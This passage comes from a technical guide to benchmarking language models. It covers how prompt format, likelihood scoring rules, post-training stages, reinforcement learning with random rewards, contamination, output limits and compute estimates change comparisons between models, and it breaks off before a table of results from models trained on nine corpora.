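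Scores can also depend on the prompt's exact wording, punctuation and spacing. The prompt might start with "Question:" or "Q:", and label the options "A." or "(A)". Many prompts end with "Answer:", and the harness then compares the probabilities of the letters. Most tokenizers have one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space before it, so the evaluator has to choose between them. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested both on 15 models. Including the space in the letter's token raised scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. This moved Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points.

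If the model has had post-training, the harness can wrap the prompt in a chat template, which adds the markers that separated conversation turns during that training. The worked examples can then go into the same message as the question, or appear as earlier turns in which the model has already answered. The placement of the examples explains much of the reversal that Li and Ni found. Llama 3.2 3B did badly with two examples in the same message, but the drop disappeared when they presented the examples as earlier turns.

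When the model writes out its answer, the evaluator also sets the temperature and the maximum answer length. Answers vary from run to run at temperatures above 0. According to Epoch AI, evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs on a small benchmark like GPQA-Diamond.

Finally, the harness has to find the answer in the output. A pattern that matches "Answer: C" would miss "You would use an anemometer", even if option C is the anemometer.

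Benchmarks for AI agents also require choosing a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's result on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 percent.

### Scoring answers by likelihood

In the cloze format, the harness has a log-probability for each possible answer and needs a rule for comparing them. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, written by the organisation behind lm-eval, describes four:

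- **Raw sum:** log P(answer | question), the sum over the answer's tokens.
- **Per token:** the raw sum divided by the number of tokens in the answer.
- **Per byte:** the raw sum divided by the number of bytes. Some evaluators count characters instead, which gives the same result for plain English.
- **Relative to an unconditional prompt:** log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | "Answer:"), which measures how much the question raises the answer's probability.

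The table below applies all four rules to the wind speed question. The numbers are invented, the byte counts include the space before the answer, and the winner under each rule is in bold.

| Answer | Tokens | Bytes | Raw sum | Per token | Per byte | Log-probability after "Answer:" alone | Relative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ruler | 1 | 6 | **−4.0** | −4.0 | −0.67 | −9.0 | 5.0 |
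| thermometer | 2 | 12 | −4.4 | −2.2 | −0.37 | −11.0 | 6.6 |
| anemometer | 3 | 11 | −6.0 | **−2.0** | −0.55 | −15.0 | **9.0** |
| graduated cylinder | 2 | 19 | −5.7 | −2.85 | **−0.30** | −12.0 | 6.3 |

The raw sum picks "ruler", a short and common word. The per-byte rule picks "graduated cylinder", which spreads its loss over 19 bytes. The other two rules pick the correct answer, "anemometer". It is a rare word, so its probability is low, but the question makes it about 8,000 times more likely (e⁹ ≈ 8,100).

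Suppose a second model gives each answer the same probability as the first model does, but its tokenizer splits "anemometer" into two tokens instead of three. The per-token score for "anemometer" falls to −3.0, so "thermometer" scores highest and the second model gets the question wrong. The other three rules give both models the same result. EleutherAI leaves the per-token rule out of lm-eval because it depends on the tokenizer.

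Gu and colleagues don't find this argument relevant, because the harness only compares answers within one model, where the tokenizer is always the same. But as the example shows, a tokenizer can still change how one model ranks the answers, by splitting one more finely than another. Gu and colleagues also note that the per-token and per-character rules differ little in practice when the answers are long or similar in length. The per-character rule has its own oddity, since it favours "yes" over "no" just because "yes" has one more letter.

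Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing an answer's score by its length often replaces a bias towards short answers with a bias towards long ones. Oostermeijer proposes a rule that calculates each answer's probability using an explicit prior over answer lengths. The rule needs no extra runs of the model and showed less length bias than either the raw sum or the length-normalised score.

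The best scoring rule varies by benchmark. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the per-character rule gave all 15 models their highest score on HellaSwag, while the unconditional rule did so on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

### Two early warnings

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. To find out why, Hugging Face ran three public implementations of MMLU on the same models and published the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*. All three normally used five worked examples, and their prompts differed only in details such as whether "Choices:" appeared before the options.

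The larger difference was in the scoring. The original MMLU code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM, Stanford's evaluation project, required the model to generate the right letter, so a model failed if any other token was more likely. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both the letter and the text of the option.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness (January 2023) |
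| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B led Falcon 40B by almost 8 points with the original code but trailed it by 4 in the harness. GPT-NeoX 20B scored about 7 points higher in the harness than under the other two methods, where it was close to chance. Contributors then changed the harness to match the original code, so scores from its older and newer versions aren't comparable.

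In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of formatting alone. They wrote a grammar that generates prompts with the same wording but different capitalization, separators, spacing and option labels. For each of 53 tasks they sampled 10 formats, keeping the worked examples and their order fixed. The median gap between a model's best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA 2 13B. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate this sensitivity.

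The 7.5-point gap between the best and worst of 10 formats is larger than the typical difference between two of them, so it overstates the risk in an ordinary comparison. The reversal rate is more useful here. When either LLaMA 2 13B or LLaMA 2 70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other model led by at least 2 points in another format 14 percent of the time. Formats that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

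### Whether newer models are still sensitive

Much of the sensitivity to prompt format may come from the scoring rule. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. For multiple-choice questions, it compared likelihood scoring with having another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether the tested model's written answer matched the correct one.

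Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 percent under likelihood scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The models' ranking also became more consistent. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models, where 1 means that every template ranked them in the same order:

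| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring | Language model as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a rule-based scorer that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's (0.96 for both). This suggests the problem is rigid scoring rather than automatic scoring in general.

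However, the experiment changed two things at once, because the models wrote out their answers for the judge but not for likelihood scoring. It also included no base models, which often can't produce a clean written answer. An average score can also stay stable while results on individual questions change. When human annotators checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions, only 52 percent of the questions had the same result (right or wrong) under all 12 templates.

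The wording of the judge's prompt can also matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus using five paraphrases of a prompt. On one task, GPT-4o's rank varied from first to third and Qwen 3.6 Plus's from first to fourth. The size of the effect depended strongly on the task, and each ranking used only 100 examples.

Other recent measurements are also mixed. *Brittlebench* (2026), which covers open and commercial models, found that changes to the input that preserve its meaning can lower performance by up to about 21 percent. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond and got averages between 74 and 80 percent. Repeated runs with a single setting varied just as much, so the test showed no clear effect of the prompt.

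Whether a small effect matters depends on how close the models' scores are. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector tasks, tested 15 models with three prompt variants. The average score for similarity to reference answers was 0.028 higher with the most specific prompt than with the most generic one, while the best and worst models differed by 0.121. The strong group stayed ahead of the weak group under every prompt, but some models moved by up to 7 places in the overall ranking.

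The prompt format often matters little when a current reasoning model writes out its answer to a simple question. Evaluators should worry more about it when they test base models, use likelihood scoring, run agents or compare models with similar scores.

### Which prompt is fair

Evaluators disagree about how to compare models fairly, and some give every model the same prompt. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) argues for this, after developers had reported MMLU scores using non-standard prompts that made comparison difficult. With a fixed, public prompt, developers can't choose whichever prompt gives their model the highest score, and others can reproduce the result. But the prompt may still suit one model better than another, which Sclar and colleagues consider a serious confound.

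Using the same prompt works best when a researcher has trained matched models to compare architectures. Those models were trained on the same text, so neither had more exposure to the format. With released models, one developer may have trained on thousands of questions in the benchmark's exact format while the other did not.

Another policy is to find the best prompt for each model. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) used automatic optimisers to choose instructions and worked examples for six models, then scored the models with HELM. The optimised prompts did significantly better overall than HELM's standard ones. But a prompt that had the models reason step by step also did significantly better, so not all of the improvement came from tailoring prompts to models.

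This policy suits someone who is choosing a model to use and is willing to spend time on the prompt. It is also the easiest policy to abuse. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied six small models that turn text into vectors and found that selectively choosing among about 40 prompts per task could put any of the six in first place. Evaluators should therefore search equally hard for every model and choose the prompts on questions that they don't use for the final score. They also need enough of these questions, because *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) warns that noise can determine which prompt looks best in a small sample.

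A third group averages over many prompts. This estimates what users get if they phrase their questions in various ways without optimising them, so it also suits choosing between shipped models. For matched models, it reduces the influence of one lucky wording. The main drawback is that 16 prompts take 16 times as many runs as one.

Averaging can also hide a real difference. Li and Ni recommend averaging over choices that a reported result doesn't mention, such as wording or option order, but not over settings it names, such as "two-shot". In their ARC-Easy comparison, averaging the results with and without examples puts Qwen2 1.5B ahead by 6.4 points, although Llama 3.2 3B was better without examples. They found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons on four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them.

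A developer comparing training recipes often has only base models to test, but wants to know which would be best after post-training. Testing in a single format can be misleading, because a base model may have learned the material but not the format. OLMES and soft-prompt tuning are two ways to deal with this.

### The OLMES standard

OLMES mostly uses the same prompt for every model, but scores each model in the format that suits it better. Gu and colleagues wrote it after finding that published scores for the same model on the same benchmark were often incompatible. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 60.2 percent on ARC-Challenge in one source and 78.6 percent in another, both with 25 worked examples. The first source used the cloze format and the second used multiple choice.

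The standard covers ten benchmarks and specifies:

- **Prompt:** Most questions start with "Question:" and end with "Answer:", with almost no further instructions, so that a base model can follow the pattern.
- **Worked examples:** There are five fixed examples per benchmark, because more rarely help. The team selected them by hand for quality and to avoid, say, four correct answers out of five being A.
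- **Likelihood rule:** In the cloze format, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA use the unconditional rule, because their answers often contain unusual words. Five benchmarks use the per-character rule. The other two use the raw sum, since length normalisation serves no purpose there.
- **Format:** The evaluator runs both the cloze and multiple-choice formats and reports the higher score.
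- **Sample:** Benchmarks with more than 1,500 questions are cut to a fixed sample of 1,000, except MMLU.

The prescribed likelihood rules scored, on average, at most 1.1 points below the best rule for each model, and the gap was usually much smaller. To check whether their particular prompt mattered, the team also made small changes to its wording, its examples or both. For five models on three benchmarks, the average over the four versions was never more than 1.4 points from the standard result.

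Proponents of a fixed prompt accept that it may disadvantage a model with unusual limitations, such as one that works only with numbered options. They think a good model should handle any reasonable prompt, and that a common standard shouldn't be adjusted for each model.

Reporting each model's higher score solves the problem of models that can't handle multiple choice, but it can mean comparing scores from different formats. On ARC-Challenge, OLMES reports a multiple-choice score of 66.9 for OLMo 7B 0424 and a cloze score of 49.7 for Falcon 7B. The gap is 17 points, but it is only 1.5 points when both models are scored in the cloze format. Some of the 17 points may therefore reflect skill with the format rather than knowledge of science. Other researchers tested this possibility by recasting ARC and HellaSwag as multiple choice. When comparing OLMES scores, it helps to check which format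 each one comes from.

### Separating knowledge from format with soft prompts

Cloze scoring requires a short list of possible answers. On open-ended questions, a base model has to write its own answer, which may be correct but in the wrong form. Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, propose briefly teaching each model the expected form before testing it.

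A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. An ordinary prompt can only produce vectors that correspond to real tokens. A soft prompt is a set of extra vectors, placed before the question, whose numbers can take any value. The evaluator trains these vectors and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged:

1. Put 10 new vectors before each question from the benchmark's training set.
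2. Run the model and measure its loss on the correct answer in the expected format.
3. Adjust only the 10 vectors to reduce the loss.
4. Stop after 80 steps, or about 640 examples, and use the same vectors on the test questions.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the vectors amount to about 0.0006 percent of the parameter count and take roughly a minute and a half to train. The team kept the training this small so that the model would learn the format but nothing new about the subject.

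To check this, they tracked two measures across seven models and seven datasets: knowledge accuracy, the share of answers that are correct in any format, and format-following accuracy, the share that are in the expected format, whether correct or not. In a blog post about the paper, Erkan reports that knowledge accuracy stayed flat during tuning while format-following accuracy rose to between 90 and 100 percent. The rise took about 40 tuning steps on multiple-choice tasks and about 80 on open-ended tasks.

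Erkan gives the example of a base model solving a word problem about seashells. The model works out the correct answer, 16, but then repeats the question and gives a wrong answer. A scorer that expects one final number in a particular format marks the response wrong. After tuning, the model writes 16 in that format and stops.

The team also tested how well the ranking of the base models predicted the ranking of their post-trained versions. Soft prompts gave better predictions than ordinary prompts with zero or three examples. That makes the method attractive to a developer who has several candidate recipes and can't post-train a model with each one. But ordinary prompts were a weak baseline. With them, the base models scored close to zero on most datasets under strict matching, so their ranking was mostly noise. A comparison with cloze scoring on the multiple-choice tasks would be a harder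 test.

Soft-prompt tuning requires access to the model's internals and a training set for the benchmark, which rules out most commercial models and some benchmarks. It also equalises only the format, so a model whose training data contained more of the benchmark's subject matter keeps that advantage.

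## Comparing base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models

Soft-prompt tuning mostly teaches a base model how to present its answers. Post-training teaches this too, but also changes how long a model reasons, which requests it refuses and how well it solves problems. Developers post-train their models in very different ways, so an evaluator has to decide which versions of two models to compare.

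### What each kind of post-training changes

Instruction tuning trains a model to predict the next token of good answers to prompts. The model learns to answer a question instead of continuing the text, to use the requested format and to stop when it has finished. This helps most on benchmarks where a program must extract the answer from the model's output. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a checkpoint of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on 100,000 reasoning examples. Adding up to 100,000 examples of following precise instructions raised its MMLU score from 52.4 to 64.1 but lowered its score on a coding benchmark by 10 points. The added examples probably taught it little about MMLU's 57 subjects, so much of the 12-point gain is likely to come from following the answer format better.

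Distillation usually means instruction tuning one model, the student, on answers from a stronger model, the teacher. If those answers include long reasoning, the student learns to reason at length too, which mainly raises its scores in mathematics and coding.

Preference training makes the better answer in each training pair more likely relative to the worse one. It tends to raise scores on chat benchmarks, where a judge compares whole answers and may reward style. Developers also use post-training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses a harmless benchmark question gets no credit for that question.

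In reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable answers, the model writes several answers to each prompt and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Benchmark results rise mostly on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems, code with tests and instructions like word limits. Models often also learn to reason for longer. Olmo 3's outputs averaged about 14,600 tokens during RL.

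Post-training can also worsen calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Pretraining rewards probabilities that match how often each token comes next. Preference training and RL reward particular answers, which can leave the model overconfident. The model's written answers may be as accurate as before, but its bits per byte and likelihood scores become harder to interpret.

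### How Olmo 3's scores change from stage to stage

Some developers release a checkpoint after every post-training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside a model, used three model families released this way: OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5. The Olmo team also published benchmark scores for each stage, and the table shows those for Olmo 3 Think 32B, the version that reasons at length. The last column shows Olmo 3.1, for which the team extended the RL stage from 750 to 2,300 steps.

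| Benchmark | Instruction tuning | Preference training | RL | Longer RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (facts about less-known topics) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
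| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The training stages after instruction tuning raised Olmo 3's MMLU score by 1 point and its IFBench score by 31. Preference training added nearly 10 points on AlpacaEval, but RL then reversed that gain. Comparisons between Olmo 3 and another model could therefore give quite different results depending on the stage and the benchmark. Some of these gains also reflect practice on similar tasks, because RL trained the model to satisfy constraints from IFBench's training set and from IFEval. On IFEval, a benchmark similar to IFBench, the score rose from 80.6 after preference training to 93.8 after RL.

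The table leaves out the base model because the team tested its base models on different benchmarks. Training stages don't always match between developers either. Apertus 1.5 went through RL before preference training, so "after the second stage" means something different for each family.

### Why "base" is no longer a clean category

Comparing base models removes differences in post-training but not in mid-training, which often includes similar material. Olmo 3's mid-training data, for example, includes instructions and written-out reasoning. Mid-training made up less than 2 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's training tokens, yet the model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during that stage. The score then fell to 54.4 when the team trained the model on long inputs.

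All three checkpoints come from before post-training, but the choice of checkpoint greatly changes the comparison with other models. The finished base model of Apertus 8B scored 29.3 on the same benchmarks, which is higher than Olmo 3 7B before mid-training but 25 points lower than the finished Olmo base model. An evaluator who wants to exclude instruction-like data may have to use a checkpoint from the end of pretraining, if the developer released one.

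The instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained categories also overlap. Olmo 3 Instruct answers without first reasoning at length, but *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that its instruction tuning started from the Think model's instruction-tuned checkpoint. That checkpoint had already been trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples.

### When the base models and the finished models disagree

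Models A and B from the earlier example scored 60 and 66 after post-training. Suppose their developers also released the base models, and that an evaluator tested them with suitable prompts:

| | Base model | After its developer's post-training | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (transformer) | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| B (hybrid) | 46 | 66 | 20 |

B is the better model as shipped. A is the better base model on this benchmark, but its 4-point lead combines the effects of architecture, tokenizer, data and compute, so it doesn't show that transformers are better than hybrids. Post-training added 10 points to A and 20 to B, but this doesn't show that B's developer has the better post-training recipe, because B's base model may have been easier to improve. Comparing A's base model with the finished B mixes all of these factors, so it can't show which released model, base model or post-training recipe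 is better.

To find out why B gained more, someone would have to apply B's post-training to A's base model. If the result is 70, B's post-training adds 20 points to either base model, and A keeps its 4-point lead when both get the same post-training. If the result is 60, B's post-training adds only 10 points to A's base model, the same as A's own post-training, and B's base model gains twice as much from it. The four scores in the table are consistent with either result.

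### Gains from random rewards

In practice, the gain from post-training can depend heavily on the base model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran RL on ten models with several kinds of reward, some of them deliberately useless. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and improved with every reward:

| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
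| --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, as the prompt requested | 13.8 |

The random and wrong rewards rarely helped Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models and sometimes made them worse. A researcher who tested a worthless RL method only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B might therefore have reported a gain of 20 points. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and using random rewards as a control.

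Researchers disagree about why random rewards help. Shao and colleagues think RL amplified a useful behavior the Qwen model already had. Before training, 65 percent of its answers contained Python code, which it had no way to run. Those answers were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. With random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to over 90 percent. Making the model begin its answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4 without training, but the same sentence cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2.

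But random rewards favour no particular answer, so something else must push the model towards code. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. They calculate that this limit favours tokens that are already likely. When they switched clipping off, the results varied by chance from run to run.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains from random rewards to contamination. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model could complete any problem from a newer benchmark. When Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady gains. They conclude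 that random rewards help the model recall answers it has memorised.

Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also found gains from random rewards in uncontaminated settings. They argue that random rewards harm a strong model less because it gives fewer wrong answers for the training to reward by accident. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards can also help Llama, but only on certain logic tasks. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, points out that these studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and considers the question open.

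### Equal scores before RL, unequal scores after

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers the clearest evidence that a base model's score doesn't predict how much it will gain from RL. Mao, Yu and colleagues ran RL on OLMo 2 7B checkpoints from different points in training, using synthetic arithmetic problems. Two checkpoints both started at 3.5 percent accuracy. With rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5 percent in its best run and the other reached 55 percent.

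Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. Later in pretraining, correct rewards worked well but random ones didn't. Once mid-training began, random rewards could also produce large gains. Mao and colleagues tested whether this was because later checkpoints wrote better answers to learn from. They took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another that had seen 5 billion more tokens, from mid-training, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

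These gains on synthetic problems suggest that contamination isn't the whole explanation. They don't directly contradict Wu and colleagues, who looked for steady gains, because results with random rewards varied widely between runs. The later checkpoint's best run ended 43 points above its starting score, about three times the average gain. A little mid-training changed how much the same model could gain from RL, which is the important result for comparing architectures. B's larger gain in the invented example could therefore easily come from the extra mathematics in its data.

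### Gains that shrink under standard evaluation

Some reported gains are large because the researchers underestimated the original model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement learning (RL) papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the original models than official or standardised evaluations did. In some cases, the model scored lower after RL than the original model did when properly evaluated.

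In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested many published models on the same software and hardware, with prompts and sampling settings suited to each model, and averaged scores over up to ten runs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3 on MATH-500, 15 points above its score before training in *Spurious Rewards*. Training with random rewards in that study raised the score by 21 points to about 71, so most of the gain may have been available without training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), adding a single worked example to the prompt raised the same model's score from 51.0 to 75.4, which supports this interpretation.

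Repeated runs matter because AIME, a popular mathematics test, has only 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated several models that other groups had trained with RL from a small distilled model. The reported gains for Open-RS were 10 to 15 percent, but the new tests found no significant improvement. Only DeepScaleR's gains held up well across benchmarks, with its score rising from 28.7 to 37.0 on AIME 2024 and from 22.3 to 30.3 on AIME 2025.

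RL helped ordinary base models more. The models in the next table all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so they share its architecture, tokenizer and pretraining:

| Post-training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| RL (LIMR) | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| RL (Oat-Zero) | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen's own post-training | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 52.3 | 39.0 | 94.1 |

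The two RL models improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the older test. Instruction tuning on reasoning generated by stronger models generally generalized better to AIME 2025.

A gain can also come from the program that reads the answers. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) scored four 7-billion-parameter models, before and after RL on mathematics, on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. Answer-reading programs from public code showed an average gain of 22.5 points. Many of them looked for the answer in a box, where the RL models had learned to put it. With a program that also recognised answers in the text, the gain was 4.0 points, so 82 percent of the original gain came from answer format. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, so the 82 percent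 figure shouldn't be applied to RL in general. Re-scoring stored outputs needs no new model runs, so this check takes very little compute.

### Different teachers

Distillation had by far the largest effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The distilled model beat the best RL model on AIME 2025 by 30 points, but part of that gap comes from its output limit of 32,768 tokens, compared with 4,096 for the RL model. If A and B had different teachers, that alone could explain a six-point gap between them.

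Even fully open models depend on teacher models. Olmo 3 Think was trained on reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and its preference training paired answers from Qwen 3 32B with worse ones from a much smaller Qwen model. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that Qwen 3 8B beats Olmo 3 Think 7B on knowledge benchmarks, for example by 85.4 to 77.8 on MMLU, mainly because it was distilled from Qwen's largest model. They didn't test this, and Qwen's much longer pretraining could also explain the gap. Evaluators can't remove a teacher's influence from a finished model, and comparing base models avoids it only if the mid-training data didn't also include the teacher's answers.

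### Unequal reasoning budgets

Reasoning models usually do better when they can write more, so the limit on output length can determine which model scores higher. Ettinger and colleagues gave every model 32,768 tokens and acknowledge that some would probably do better with more. K2-V2's developers, for instance, use a limit of 128,000. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced scores by different amounts depending on the model and the benchmark.

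Evaluators should report how often each model reaches its token limit. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) dropped one small model from their analysis because it exceeded its own limit of 4,096 tokens in 54 percent of cases. Measuring accuracy at several limits also helps, because one model may lead at 4,000 tokens and another at 32,000.

Some models let the evaluator switch reasoning on or off and so measure how much of a score depends on it. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that reasoning improved accuracy on grade-school maths problems, but less in larger models. If a model has no such switch, the evaluator can try inserting an empty reasoning block before the answer, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* did with Olmo 3 Think.

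Models with the same token limit can cost different amounts to run. If a hybrid model costs less per token than a transformer, it can generate more reasoning tokens for the same money. Someone choosing a model to use should count that as an advantage and compare scores at equal cost or equal time. A researcher who wants to know which architecture reasons better per token should keep the token limits equal.

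### Three ways to compare

The choice of versions determines both the cost of a comparison and what it can support:

| Comparison | Cost | What it can support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base with base | Evaluation only, if both base models are available | Which base model is better on this test |
| Same post-training for both | Post-training two models | Which base model gives the better result with this recipe |
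| Finished systems | Evaluation only | Which system is better to use, but nothing about architecture |

Researchers interested in architecture would naturally compare base models, although these still differ in data, tokenizer and compute. Developers care about how models perform after post-training, when the better base model may no longer be the better model.

Giving both base models the same post-training deals with that problem but takes more compute. For Olmo 3 32B, all of post-training took about 9 days, compared with 47 for the base model. The RL run for the 7B Think model took 15 days, which better software later cut to 6. An evaluator can avoid most of this compute by using instruction tuning alone, or by briefly fine-tuning both models on the benchmark's task, but the result is weak evidence of how the models would respond to RL.

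A shared recipe may also favour the model its developers designed it for. The Olmo team chose learning rates by trying several, and removed RL prompts that their own 7B model solved more than 62.5 percent of the time. The remaining prompts might be too easy or too hard for another base model. A fairer test would tune the learning rate and filter the prompts separately for each model, using the same procedure and amount of compute.

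## Accounting for training data and compute

Giving two base models the same post-training doesn't remove the differences in their pretraining. One may have learned from better text, more text, or text that included some of the benchmark's questions. Developers often publish a model's size and number of training tokens, which give a rough estimate of its training compute. They publish the training data much less often, and changing the data can matter more than tripling the compute.

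### Estimating compute from size and tokens

The usual estimate of six times the parameters (N) times the training tokens (D), or 6ND, comes from counting the operations that a dense model needs for each token:

1. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N.
2. To learn from the error, the training software works backwards through the layers. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the prediction did, which adds 4N.
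3. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole run.

Training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × (1.7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 1.0 × 10²² operations.

The 6ND formula leaves out the computation that attention layers use to compare tokens with each other, which grows with input length. When Nezhurina and colleagues measured the speed of their hardware, they added 12Lsh operations per token for this, where L is the number of layers, s the input length and h the width of the model's internal vectors. For their 1.7-billion-parameter model, which has 24 layers and a width of 2,048, this term adds about 24 percent to the estimate with inputs of 4,096 tokens and 94 percent with inputs of 16,384 tokens. Hybrid models do less of this computation, so estimates based on 6ND can leave out a difference in compute between a hybrid and a transformer trained on long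 inputs.

For mixture-of-experts models, N is the number of parameters used per token, because these models contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models, allows a direct comparison because the team trained a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same 21.9 trillion tokens. Excluding the layers that depend on vocabulary size, the dense model has 32.2 billion parameters, while the mixture-of-experts model has 36.2 billion but uses only 4.7 billion per token.

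| Model | N used in the formula | Estimated compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 32.2 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Mixture-of-experts, active parameters | 4.7 billion | 6.1 × 10²³ |
| Mixture-of-experts, all parameters | 36.2 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |

The middle row gives the right compute estimate for the mixture-of-experts model, which used about a seventh of the dense model's compute and scored within a few points of it on every benchmark. An estimate based on all its parameters would wrongly suggest that it used more compute than the dense model. It still needs enough memory to hold all 36 billion parameters.

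The formula also omits the compute used to generate training data with other models. The *K2-Horizon* team generated about 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text with language models. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so a teacher with 20 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10²² operations to generate 1 trillion tokens, four times as many as it takes to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on them. The same omission affects distilled models, whose developers rarely include the teacher's compute in their figures.

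### Nine corpora under one training procedure

Measuring the effect of training data requires changing the data and nothing else. For open-sci-ref-0.02, Nezhurina and colleagues trained dense transformers with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters on nine corpora (collections of training text), using the same tokenizer, transformer design and training procedure each time. They trained every model on 300 billion tokens, and also trained the largest size on 1 trillion tokens of the three best corpora. They ran all models on 11 benchmarks, mostly English tests of knowledge and common sense, and included several published models as reference points.

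The table shows a selection. The first seven rows are open-sci-ref models with 1.7 billion parameters, and the last four are published models.

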